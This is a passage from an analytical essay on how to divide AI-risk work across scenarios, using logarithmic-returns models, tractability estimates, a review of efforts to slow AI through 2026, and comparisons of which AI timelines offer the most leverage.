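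Ladish also distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. A planner who assumes that companies will adopt safety techniques loses nothing if every route to survival requires it, because no other plan would have saved her. But if some routes do not require it, the assumption makes her ignore them. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of all the routes, and Collman thought nobody had it.

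### Dividing up a whole field

Weighting gives an exact answer to the question of how much less work a hard scenario should get, if returns are logarithmic. Suppose a field has R people in total, and r of them work on a given scenario. Let

w = probability × stakes × tractability

for that scenario. If tractability stays constant as the number of people grows, the expected value of the work is w × ln(r), plus a constant. One more person then adds

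w ÷ r

If this quantity were higher for one scenario than for another, the field could do more good by moving a person across. In the best division, then, w ÷ r has the same value for every scenario. Calling that value λ gives r = w ÷ λ. Since the people working on all the scenarios must add up to R,

r ÷ R = w ÷ (sum of w over all scenarios)

Each scenario's share of the field is proportional to its probability times its stakes times its tractability. The formula no longer includes neglectedness because it describes the final division of people, not where the next person should go.

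Take two scenarios with equal stakes, one likely but hard to influence and the other less likely but easier.

| | Hard scenario | Tractable scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 10% |
| Tractability | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Probability × tractability | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Best share of the field | 23% | 77% |

The tractable scenario is a third as likely as the hard one but gets more than three times as many people. The hard scenario still gets nearly a quarter of the field.

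Even so, the next person should often work on the hard scenario. If 100 people out of 1,000 work on the hard scenario and 900 on the tractable one, an extra person adds 0.003 ÷ 100 by working on the hard scenario and 0.01 ÷ 900 by working on the tractable one. They would therefore do 2.7 times as much good on the hard scenario, because it has less than its best share of people.

In this model, giving the hard scenario too little work is also a worse mistake than giving it too much. Compared with the best division, cutting its share to 1% loses about three and a half times as much value as splitting the work evenly. Researchers who are unsure of their tractability estimates therefore have some reason to avoid very small shares.

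### When the right share is zero

The formula above can never recommend zero, but this is a quirk of the mathematics. As r approaches zero, w ÷ r grows without limit, so the formula treats the first few minutes of work on a scenario as almost infinitely valuable. A more realistic version replaces ln(r) with

ln(1 + x ÷ c)

where x is the number of people the field assigns to the scenario and c is a constant. One way to read c is as useful work that happens anyway, such as general research on AI or the efforts of people outside the field. The first assigned person then adds w ÷ c, which is finite. If that is less than the same person would add elsewhere, the scenario should get nobody.

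To see how this works, suppose c is 50 people for both scenarios in the example. Setting the marginal values equal gives these divisions.

| People in the field | Assigned to the hard scenario | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 19 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 204 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 2,281 | 23% |

The hard scenario should get nobody until the field has about 117 people. After that, its share rises towards the 23% that the simpler formula gave. The probabilities, stakes and tractability values are the same in every row. So the advice that nobody should work on a scenario can become wrong as the field grows, and a field that has grown quickly may still be following it.

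Set-up work strengthens the case for assigning nobody to the hard scenario. Suppose 20 people must build tools and learn the subject before anyone can make progress. A field of 200 people should then drop the scenario, because the 19 people it would otherwise have assigned are too few to finish the set-up, and assigning more would take too many from the tractable scenario. A field of 1,000 should still work on the hard scenario.

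Thresholds have a similar effect. If negotiating a treaty takes 300 people and any smaller effort achieves nothing, the right number is either zero or at least 300. Giving the treaty 23% of a 1,000-person field would waste 230 people's work. But this assumes the threshold is known. If it could be anywhere between 1 and 600 people, each extra person has some chance of being the one who reaches it, so smaller efforts have positive expected value.

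Zero is also right when work on a scenario would do more harm than good, or when its tractability really is nil.

### One researcher and the whole field

A single researcher can be right to ignore a scenario even when the field should assign hundreds of people to it. In the 1,000-person field above, moving one person changes the marginal value of work on either scenario by less than half a percent, so she has no reason to split her year 20/80 to match the ideal division. If she did, she would have to learn two subjects and would probably do worse work on both. At the ideal division, an extra year of an average worker's time is worth the same on either scenario, so she should choose the one that best suits her skills. A lawyer might spend her whole career on one scenario and an engineer on the other.

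If all 1,000 people follow the advice to work on the most tractable scenario, nobody will work on the hard one. With the numbers above, the first person to return to the hard scenario would then do about six times as much good as an extra person on the tractable one. So a researcher who wants to drop a scenario needs to know how many people are still working on it, as well as how hard it is.

If nobody works on an area, mistakes in other areas also become harder to find. A commenter on *Focus on technical solutions to x-risk rather than political or societal* warns that people who study only technical problems may not realise that a societal problem makes their solution unworkable. The commenter's example is "oracle" AI, a system that only answers questions. Researchers debated at length how to keep such a system in its box, or how to design it so that it wouldn't try to leave. But if companies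 would profit from giving the system more freedom, they might soon let it out of even a perfect box. If nobody studied companies' incentives, the field could discover this only after solving the technical problem.

Specialists in a dropped scenario can also make the remaining work more valuable by helping to put its results into practice. The value of safety research, for example, depends partly on the smaller area of implementation, because a safety technique does little good if nobody adopts it. According to *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, quick estimates put funding for implementing safety ideas at less than 10% of funding for research, leaving few teams able to turn technical ideas into enforceable standards. This low share doesn't prove that implementation is underfunded, since the best share depends on what the work can achieve.

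The field can also fail in the opposite way, if each person plans around a different assumption. One commenter on Ladish's essay imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff" that was often at cross-purposes. One group might help a leading company move faster because it assumes a careful leader is humanity's best hope, while another tries to slow the same company down. Both plans could be reasonable given each group's assumptions and still cancel out. A team can avoid some of this by agreeing on rough probabilities for the scenarios before its members specialise, so that each member knows in which other scenarios her plan might do harm.

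## How reliable is a judgment that little can be done?

Giving a hard scenario a small share of the effort only makes sense if someone has judged its difficulty roughly right. That judgment is a forecast about work that mostly hasn't happened, and people can be very confident about it on little evidence. One way to check it is to model problems whose difficulty is unknown, which puts rough limits on how much their tractability is likely to differ. Another is to compare past judgments with what happened. Around 2022, many people who worried about AI believed that nobody could slow its development or regulate its developers, and enough has happened since to make that comparison.

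### Problems of unknown difficulty

Some hard problems, such as giving every child a laptop, would be expensive to solve, but a competent planner could estimate the cost. Nobody can estimate the cost of fusion power or machine superintelligence, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 estimate for fusion uses a model he designed for such problems.

In the model, a problem has a difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. Nobody knows D, and Cotton-Barratt suggests a test for how deep this ignorance has to be for the model to apply: for any amount X, the probability that D lies between X and 10X should be no more than about 30%. The probability then has to spread over several factors of ten. He treats it as flat on a logarithmic scale, so that D is as likely to be between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If x is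 the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that spending z in total will solve the problem is

ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Each doubling of z raises this chance by the same amount, ln(2) ÷ ln(y ÷ x), so expected returns are logarithmic. This holds even if each problem is solved in a sudden jump, because the curve is smooth only as a result of our not knowing where the jump is.

Suppose the difficulty could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 person-years. That range covers four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in effort has a 25% chance of containing the solution and each doubling has a chance of about 7.5%. As work goes on without success, people can rule out the lower values and the remaining probability spreads over a narrower range. After z person-years of failure, the chance that one more will solve the problem is about

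1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z))

| Person-years spent without success | Chance that the next doubling solves it | Chance that one more person-year solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 0.004% |

Tractability rises down the table, but the value of one more person falls because doubling the field takes many more people. Someone who joins a crowded field and sees little progress per person may therefore be working on a quite tractable problem.

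The rise in the middle column depends on being sure that 100,000 person-years would be enough. Cotton-Barratt also describes a version with no upper limit, called a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of effort has the same chance of success, however much work has already failed. Some problems are also impossible to solve. If a planner starts by giving a 20% chance that this problem is impossible, 10,000 person-years of failure should raise that to 50%, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success instead of 30%.

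Even strongly suspecting that a problem is impossible has a limited effect on the value of working on it. Cotton-Barratt notes that if a problem has probability p of being soluble, working on it is worth p times what it would be worth if the problem were known to be soluble. Someone who is 90% sure that a problem is impossible should therefore value the work at a tenth of what it would otherwise be worth. Cutting the value a thousandfold for this reason takes 99.9% confidence, and few people can justify that much confidence about a question of politics or future technology.

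The model fails where people know more than it assumes. If a task includes a part that predictably takes 1,000 units of work, doing less than that is useless. If people already know a slow method that takes 100,000, much of the probability lies near that figure. Deadlines also matter. Cotton-Barratt has pointed out that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often makes the solution come sooner without affecting whether anyone ever finds it. This is less comforting when the solution has to arrive by a particular time, as it may with AI.

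He also warns that a single pessimistic best guess can hide cases where a problem is easier than expected and extra effort decides the outcome.

### Kwa's hundredfold range

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to argue that people exaggerate differences in tractability. He imagines a conversation in which Amy thinks Cause A is 300 times larger in scale than Cause B. Bernard agrees but still wants to put significant resources into B, because A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks Bernard has made a much stronger claim than he realises.

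Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable has a 1% chance per doubling, so reaching a 10% chance would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present resources. He thinks that most problems that are soluble in theory are more tractable than this. He writes that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have far more than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or doing other very difficult things. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the baseline, a single doubling would almost certainly solve it, and large neglected problems are rarely that easy. Most problems worth considering therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline, a hundredfold range in all.

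80,000 Hours' scoring tables allow solvability to vary by four orders of magnitude, compared with eight for scale and six for neglectedness. Kwa thinks the real spread is more like two or three. If he is right, a judgment that a scenario is hard to influence will often not outweigh a large difference in stakes or in the number of people already working on it.

One reader asked whether Kwa had assumed his conclusion, and to some extent he had. He replied that he was assuming that tractability doesn't change much with neglectedness, and that the narrow range follows from that. The assumption is reasonable for someone who knows only that a problem is unsolved, but weaker for someone who has tried to solve it. In the comments, readers debated the case of a school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without success. One argued that another 100 hours must give her more than a 1%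 chance of solving it, since she might find a trick. A sceptic answered that she has probably used every tool she knows by then, so less than 1% is a sensible guess unless she can learn new ones.

Another reader suspected that the range is narrow partly because of how people describe problems. Fewer than a tenth of the world's people are undernourished, yet nobody calls undernourishment 90% solved. People tend to define a problem as what remains to be done, and to leave out anything too vast for them to affect noticeably. If so, Kwa's hundredfold range partly reflects which problems get onto lists. The range is still useful to a planner choosing from such a list, but it is little help in judging a scenario described in unusually broad terms, such as "competition between states makes everyone reckless".

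### When a problem really is intractable

Kwa names three situations in which his range does not apply, and each of them gives a sceptic something specific to show.

Returns may be far from logarithmic. Clearing rubbish from a backyard takes effort in proportion to the amount of rubbish, however many people have already helped. A commenter gives the example of a COVID vaccine at the start of the pandemic. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because $2 million can't pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a great difference.

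A problem may also be unsolvable in principle, as teleportation would be if the laws of physics forbid it, or solvable but with no known plan for solving it. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin. A commenter noted that MIRI similarly saw no promising way to approach the core of the AI risk problem. If MIRI is right, alignment itself, the field's main subject, would fall outside Kwa's range.

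Kwa treats neglectedness and tractability as separate, but one of the best objections in the comments is that an empty field is often empty for a reason. Rules on foreign funding, for example, might stop a donor from spending money on a brilliant plan to cut air pollution in China. The same commenter had studied adaptation to extreme heat and decided against recommending it to donors because no organisations existed to take their money. Money can eventually create an organisation, but it may never overcome a legal ban. In both cases, the next doubling of a tiny budget does much less than Kwa's baseline implies, and the budget's small size is a warning sign of this.

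It may also be unclear whether an action helps or harms. One commenter gives the example of wild animals, whose welfare people understand so poorly that almost any intervention might make things worse. Another reports that the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser said nearly all the AI governance interventions he examined were as likely to do net harm as net good. This uncertainty weakens Kwa's argument more than simple difficulty would. His lower limit assumes that a thousandfold increase in resources must achieve something, but if nobody can tell good interventions from bad ones, the increase might only produce more of both.

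Kwa's range is therefore best treated as a starting point. Someone who says one scenario is a thousand times less tractable than another should be able to give a specific reason: a threshold, an impossibility, the lack of any plan, a barrier that keeps resources out, or real doubt about whether the work would help or harm. If they can't, their estimate should be no lower than about a tenth of the baseline.

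### The case against slowing AI

People who doubted in 2022 that anyone could slow AI did name obstacles, and they named several different ones.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought that trying to regulate would backfire by making AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better), five others will be able to as well. Even if all the powerful developers held back together, he argued, they would only postpone the danger unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide.

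The blogger Scott Alexander took up the question in an August 2022 essay, also released as a recording (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He compared the AI world to one where oil companies and environmental activists belong to the same community and go to the same parties. He worried mainly that a slowdown would hold back the most careful companies and countries while reckless ones caught up, that coordinating the whole world looked extremely hard, and that safety researchers would lose valuable friends inside AI companies by campaigning.

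In *Ways to buy time*, Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022) urged more alignment researchers to work on slowing AI down. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at an AI lab, replied that about half of their proposals would probably do net harm if done poorly, as he expected most would be. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and only two gave an argument that he didn't think was clearly flawed. He feared that large-scale outreach would spread bad arguments. He liked the other half of the proposals but thought that safety teams at AI companies were already doing that work and were much better placed to do it.

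So the view that slowing AI was hopeless combined a prediction about politics, a prediction about how AI researchers would react, a claim that any delay would be short, and a worry about doing harm. Evidence against one of these may be irrelevant to the others.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, answered them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She criticized a double standard among people who were willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. She had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, though she tentatively guessed yes. She mainly asked people to think about it before ruling it out.

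Grace listed technologies that she believed were valuable but that people had held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, human cloning, the genetic modification of humans and geoengineering. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also be slow when nobody is resisting it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people assume.

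She then questioned whether AI developers are really in an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, but a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. Each player therefore does best by building, regardless of what the other does. Grace then added a chance that building AI destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10 units. If that chance is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so both holding back becomes a stable outcome.

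Let q be the chance of destruction. Under her payoffs, a player whose rival holds back expects 9 − 20q from building and 0 from holding back, so the player should build only if q is below 45%. If the rival builds, the player expects −1 − 10q from building too and −10 from holding back, so the player should build if q is below 90%.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the rival builds | Best choice if the rival holds back |
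|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. Players who believed that figure would be in an ordinary arms race under her payoffs, the opposite of what she wanted to show. But her payoffs, which she says are invented, make extinction no worse than losing the race. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the probability below which players are in an ordinary arms race falls from 45% to about 8%, in the middle of the surveyed range. Whether restraint is stable therefore depends on how likely decision-makers think disaster is and how much worse than defeat they consider it, and evidence or argument can change both.

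Grace replied to Yudkowsky that even a short delay can be worth a lot, because a year gives eight billion people time to improve the situation, and politics and public opinion can change quickly. She suspected that people tend to treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited, so they dismiss a regulation as worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project, or a pause if it can't last forever.

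### What governments did

For a while, people who doubted that much could be done seemed to be right. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and no leading developer agreed. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

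A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

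European lawmakers passed a broad AI Act in 2024. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images. The European record therefore supports both sides, since it shows that governments can regulate AI and can also delay some of the rules after passing them.

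The US government also intervened directly. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, a newsletter. Few people in 2022 would have expected this from a government thought unwilling to obstruct a popular technology. But these were restrictions on selling models, and a company can keep training new models while it waits to sell its existing ones.

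### What AI companies did

Byrnes and Alexander had feared that calls for caution would turn AI researchers against the safety community. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. They said that the tools to do this did not yet exist and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

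In September, Anthropic's chief executive joined them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the end of the day. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

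On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. He says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

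Compared with the predictions of 2022, the record is mixed.

| Prediction | Record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments won't regulate a technology that creates jobs and cures diseases | Wrong: three US states and the EU have passed laws, though the EU has postponed some duties |
| Calls for caution will make enemies of AI researchers | Mostly wrong inside the companies, where many employees and several chief executives have made such calls themselves |
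| Regulation won't slow AI research | Still standing: the state laws mainly require disclosure, reporting and audits |
| Restraint by the leading developers would bring only a short delay | Untested, because they haven't held back together |

Grace also made a checkable guess, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce "a decent slow-down". Several of them now say they are convinced, but the only training delay any of them has announced is Anthropic's. This counts somewhat against her guess, although only three months have passed since they agreed.

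### Something moved, but did the risk fall?

A law or a training delay shows that someone could change something, but not necessarily that the change made a catastrophe less likely. Published estimates of how much such changes reduce the risk have so far been small.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models how AI might develop, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This is about 5 to 7% of the delay. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two statements are compatible, because Amodei was describing how much six weeks matters to a company in a close race, while the forecasters were estimating how much later dangerous AI arrives in the world.

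Waiting periods do better in the models because they apply to every new frontier model. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has begun with 14 days as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this proposal with the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect was limited because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

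Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and shorter delays would help in proportion. A delay of 126 days would then cut it by 0.7 points, 37 days by 0.2 points, and two and a half days by about 0.014 points. Nobody has measured the 2-point figure, and the benefit may not be proportional to the length of the delay. But the example shows how events that all count as "slowing AI" can differ fiftyfold in how much they reduce the risk.

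The date also doesn't fully measure the effect of Anthropic's decision. If the company uses the six weeks to protect its model from theft, the risk could fall by more than a 2- or 3-day change in the date would suggest. But the risk could rise if a less careful rival uses that time to take the lead, as Alexander worried in 2022. So far there is no good evidence for either outcome.

Critics of the company think the steps are far too small. Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and had accused Amodei of proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would delay that point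 by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

Arguments for regulation show the same gap between action and effect. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises a later essay in which Alexander defends safety rules against the charge that they would make the US fall behind. He argues that such rules add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. That low cost is a good reason to expect that legislators can pass the rules, but it also means the rules will hardly slow anything down. They could still reduce risk in other ways, for instance if an audit finds a dangerous flaw before a company releases a model. New York's law isn't in force yet and Illinois's audits are more than a year away, so it is too early to look for that effect in either state.

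Amodei now makes a similar judgment about a more ambitious goal. Lifland quotes him as saying, in the essay that announced the delay, that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and his colleagues disagree. They think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement.

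When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is partly predicting his own behaviour, because he runs one of the companies that would have to pause. His saying so may also make other companies less willing to try. The reasons he gives, including competition with authoritarian states, could still be correct. But agreement among the heads of AI companies that something is infeasible shouldn't count as several independent observations.

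### Choosing the cases

This history may overstate how often pessimistic judgments are wrong. People remember the belief that nobody could regulate AI because part of it turned out to be wrong. Pessimistic judgments that turn out to be right attract less attention, since nothing happens. Grace's list of restrained technologies has the same weakness. She collected cases in which people slowed a technology down, but a fair test would also need cases in which they tried and failed.

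We should expect a few successes even when pessimism is justified. Suppose someone correctly gives each of ten measures a 5% chance of passing. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Three successes would be much stronger evidence against the estimate, because the chance of that is only about 1%. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois resemble one another, and a state can copy another's wording and be encouraged by its example, so the three laws are closer to one surprise than to three.

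Several attempts also remain blocked. No government has imposed a general pause on training or adopted the AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, described in Axios' *First look* (2026). The employees' request for an international effort has not been met. These measures would slow AI the most, while most of those that succeeded involve companies describing what they are doing. The sceptics of 2022 seem to have been too pessimistic about modest measures, but they have not yet been shown wrong about strong ones.

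Even the successes may be weak evidence of movability, which depends on what extra effort changes. AI became much more capable after 2022, and legislators might have acted without encouragement from safety advocates. In the comment where he criticised mass outreach, Shah also predicted a major shift towards taking AI risk seriously as AGI became more "visceral" to people, and he saw his own job as adding some good beliefs to it. If he was right, campaigners in 2022 can claim only some of the credit for the shift in opinion, which was partly a change in circumstances that made later effort more effective.

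Better evidence would come from predictions recorded before the result is known, with a date, a probability and a definition of success that separates passing a measure from slowing AI or reducing risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has estimated how likely policymakers are to adopt its 2040 plan, and according to Lawfare he has already revised that estimate.

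## Which AI timelines offer the most influence?

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing AI research without human help. Most arguments about them concern which date is most likely, but a smaller dispute concerns which timelines safety work should focus on to do the most good. Some researchers think people should plan as though powerful AI will arrive very soon, partly because few others are preparing for that. Others think later dates deserve at least as much attention. People on both sides have put numbers on their views, so readers can check how much the answer depends on each guess.

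### The sums from 2015

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at an early case, where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (by 2035), with work aimed at a late case, where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone considered the late case much more likely. But people have a better idea of what will be useful in the early case, and each of them can contribute a larger share of the work because there is less time for others to join.

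His first model counts only the direct effect of the work. It assumes logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work the problem will have received by its deadline. The value of early-case work relative to late-case work is then

(probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (relevance of today's work to early ÷ its relevance to late) × (total work on late ÷ total work on early)

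Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late case, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case as to the late one, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work in total.

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

A year of direct work on the early case was therefore worth about three times as much, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

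In the second model, past work attracts more work. Suppose a field has done 100 person-years of work and someone adds one more, an increase of 1%. The field then stays 1% larger than it would have been, so by the time it reaches 10,000 person-years, the extra year has grown to about 100 additional person-years. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success at any size. The value of an extra year therefore depends on how much work the problem has already received, not on the deadline, because one year is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one.

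0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66

By this sum, work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case.

Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions. The first leaves out anyone today's work might attract to the field, and the second assumes that the field keeps growing exponentially until the deadline. He thought the truth lay between them. The difference between the models also suggests that people preparing for late AI should put much of their effort into attracting attention and more work to the problem, while people preparing for early AI should work on it directly.

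His result for direct work depends heavily on a few inputs. The table changes one at a time and keeps the other medians.

| Assumption | Value of early-case work relative to late-case work |
|---|---|
| All median estimates | 3.3 |
| Early and late equally likely | 15 |
| Late problem gets only 1.4 times as much work (the lowest estimate) | 0.46 |
| Value of extra work falls with the square root of total work | 1.04 |
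| Value of extra work doesn't fall at all | 0.33 |

The last two rows drop the assumption of logarithmic returns, which Cotton-Barratt admitted was "doing quite a bit of work". The researchers also disagreed widely. Combining the lowest answer to each question gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153, though perhaps nobody gave either set of answers. Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. He was more confident that neither case was better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical opportunity in the other.

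He suspected that researchers would neglect the scenario where AI arrives early, for a social reason. If someone gives early AI a 1% chance and it doesn't come, people will later think the chance was practically zero. It is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on work that will very probably look like a waste.

The early case now looks far more likely than it did. The median ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance of AI by 2035, assuming it arrives within the 70 years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If this forecast is right, a field that had dropped the early case in 2015 as less likely would have spent a decade preparing for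 the wrong scenario.

### Three dates for automated research

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compared scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimated the leverage of work in each scenario without considering how likely the scenario was.

In the 2027 scenario, one of the current leading American companies very probably reaches advanced AI first, and AI then improves very quickly. Governments have adopted little AI and have no binding international agreement about it. The safety community is fairly rich but can't spend most of its money effectively in time. In the 2035 scenario, China may well lead, other companies or a government project may have overtaken the current leaders, and society has had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, the United States and China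 are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, so people may have time to use large numbers of human-level AI workers on safety problems.

Forethought distinguishes two ways to improve these futures. Let s be the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and let v be the value of the future if there is no takeover, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The expected value is s × v. A project that raises s by a small amount Δs gains

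Δs × v

and a project that raises v by Δv gains

s × Δv

Taylor and MacAskill call the first gain takeover impact and the second trajectory impact. Making AI systems safer to use could have takeover impact, while preventing a coup or improving public reasoning could have trajectory impact. Many projects have both, but Taylor and MacAskill treat them separately for simplicity.

The first gain depends on v, how well the surviving world would go, so even someone who cares only about takeover has to estimate v. People who argue for short timelines often compare only Δs, the amount of risk that work could remove.

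### Checking the estimates

To estimate v, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in near-best futures, and that any of four failures would make such a future almost impossible to reach. Each probability in the table below assumes that humanity has avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
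|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme power concentration | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect well or to combine different values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
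| Value of the future, recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The one substantial discrepancy is in Taylor's figures for 2045:

0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 ≈ 0.157

With the published value of 0.14, the future is worth 93% more in Taylor's 2035 scenario than in her 2045 scenario. The recomputed advantage is about 75%, while MacAskill's rises only from 58% to 62%. The order of the scenarios stays the same, and both Taylor and MacAskill still value the 2035 future most. Its advantage over the 2027 future is 31% on Taylor's figures and 56% on MacAskill's.

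Taylor and MacAskill differ far more about the absolute value than about the ranking. Taylor's values are roughly four to five times MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill gives some weight to a narrow view of what counts as "good enough" values. Most of this gap cancels out when they compare dates, but it matters to someone choosing between types of work. If v is only 0.068, preventing a takeover saves much less value than it would at 0.275, and there is more room to improve what comes afterwards.

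The ranking depends heavily on the least certain rows. Taylor gives humanity a 55% chance of avoiding failures of reflection and failures in combining values in the 2035 scenario, but 40% in the 2045 one. She calls these numbers "illegible guesses". If she had put 55% in both, the advantage of 2035 over 2045 would fall to 27%, and the 2045 future would be slightly more valuable than the 2027 one. MacAskill was also particularly unsure about this row. The authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 future first. Before calculating the results, they had expected later dates to look best.

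### Where power concentration comes from

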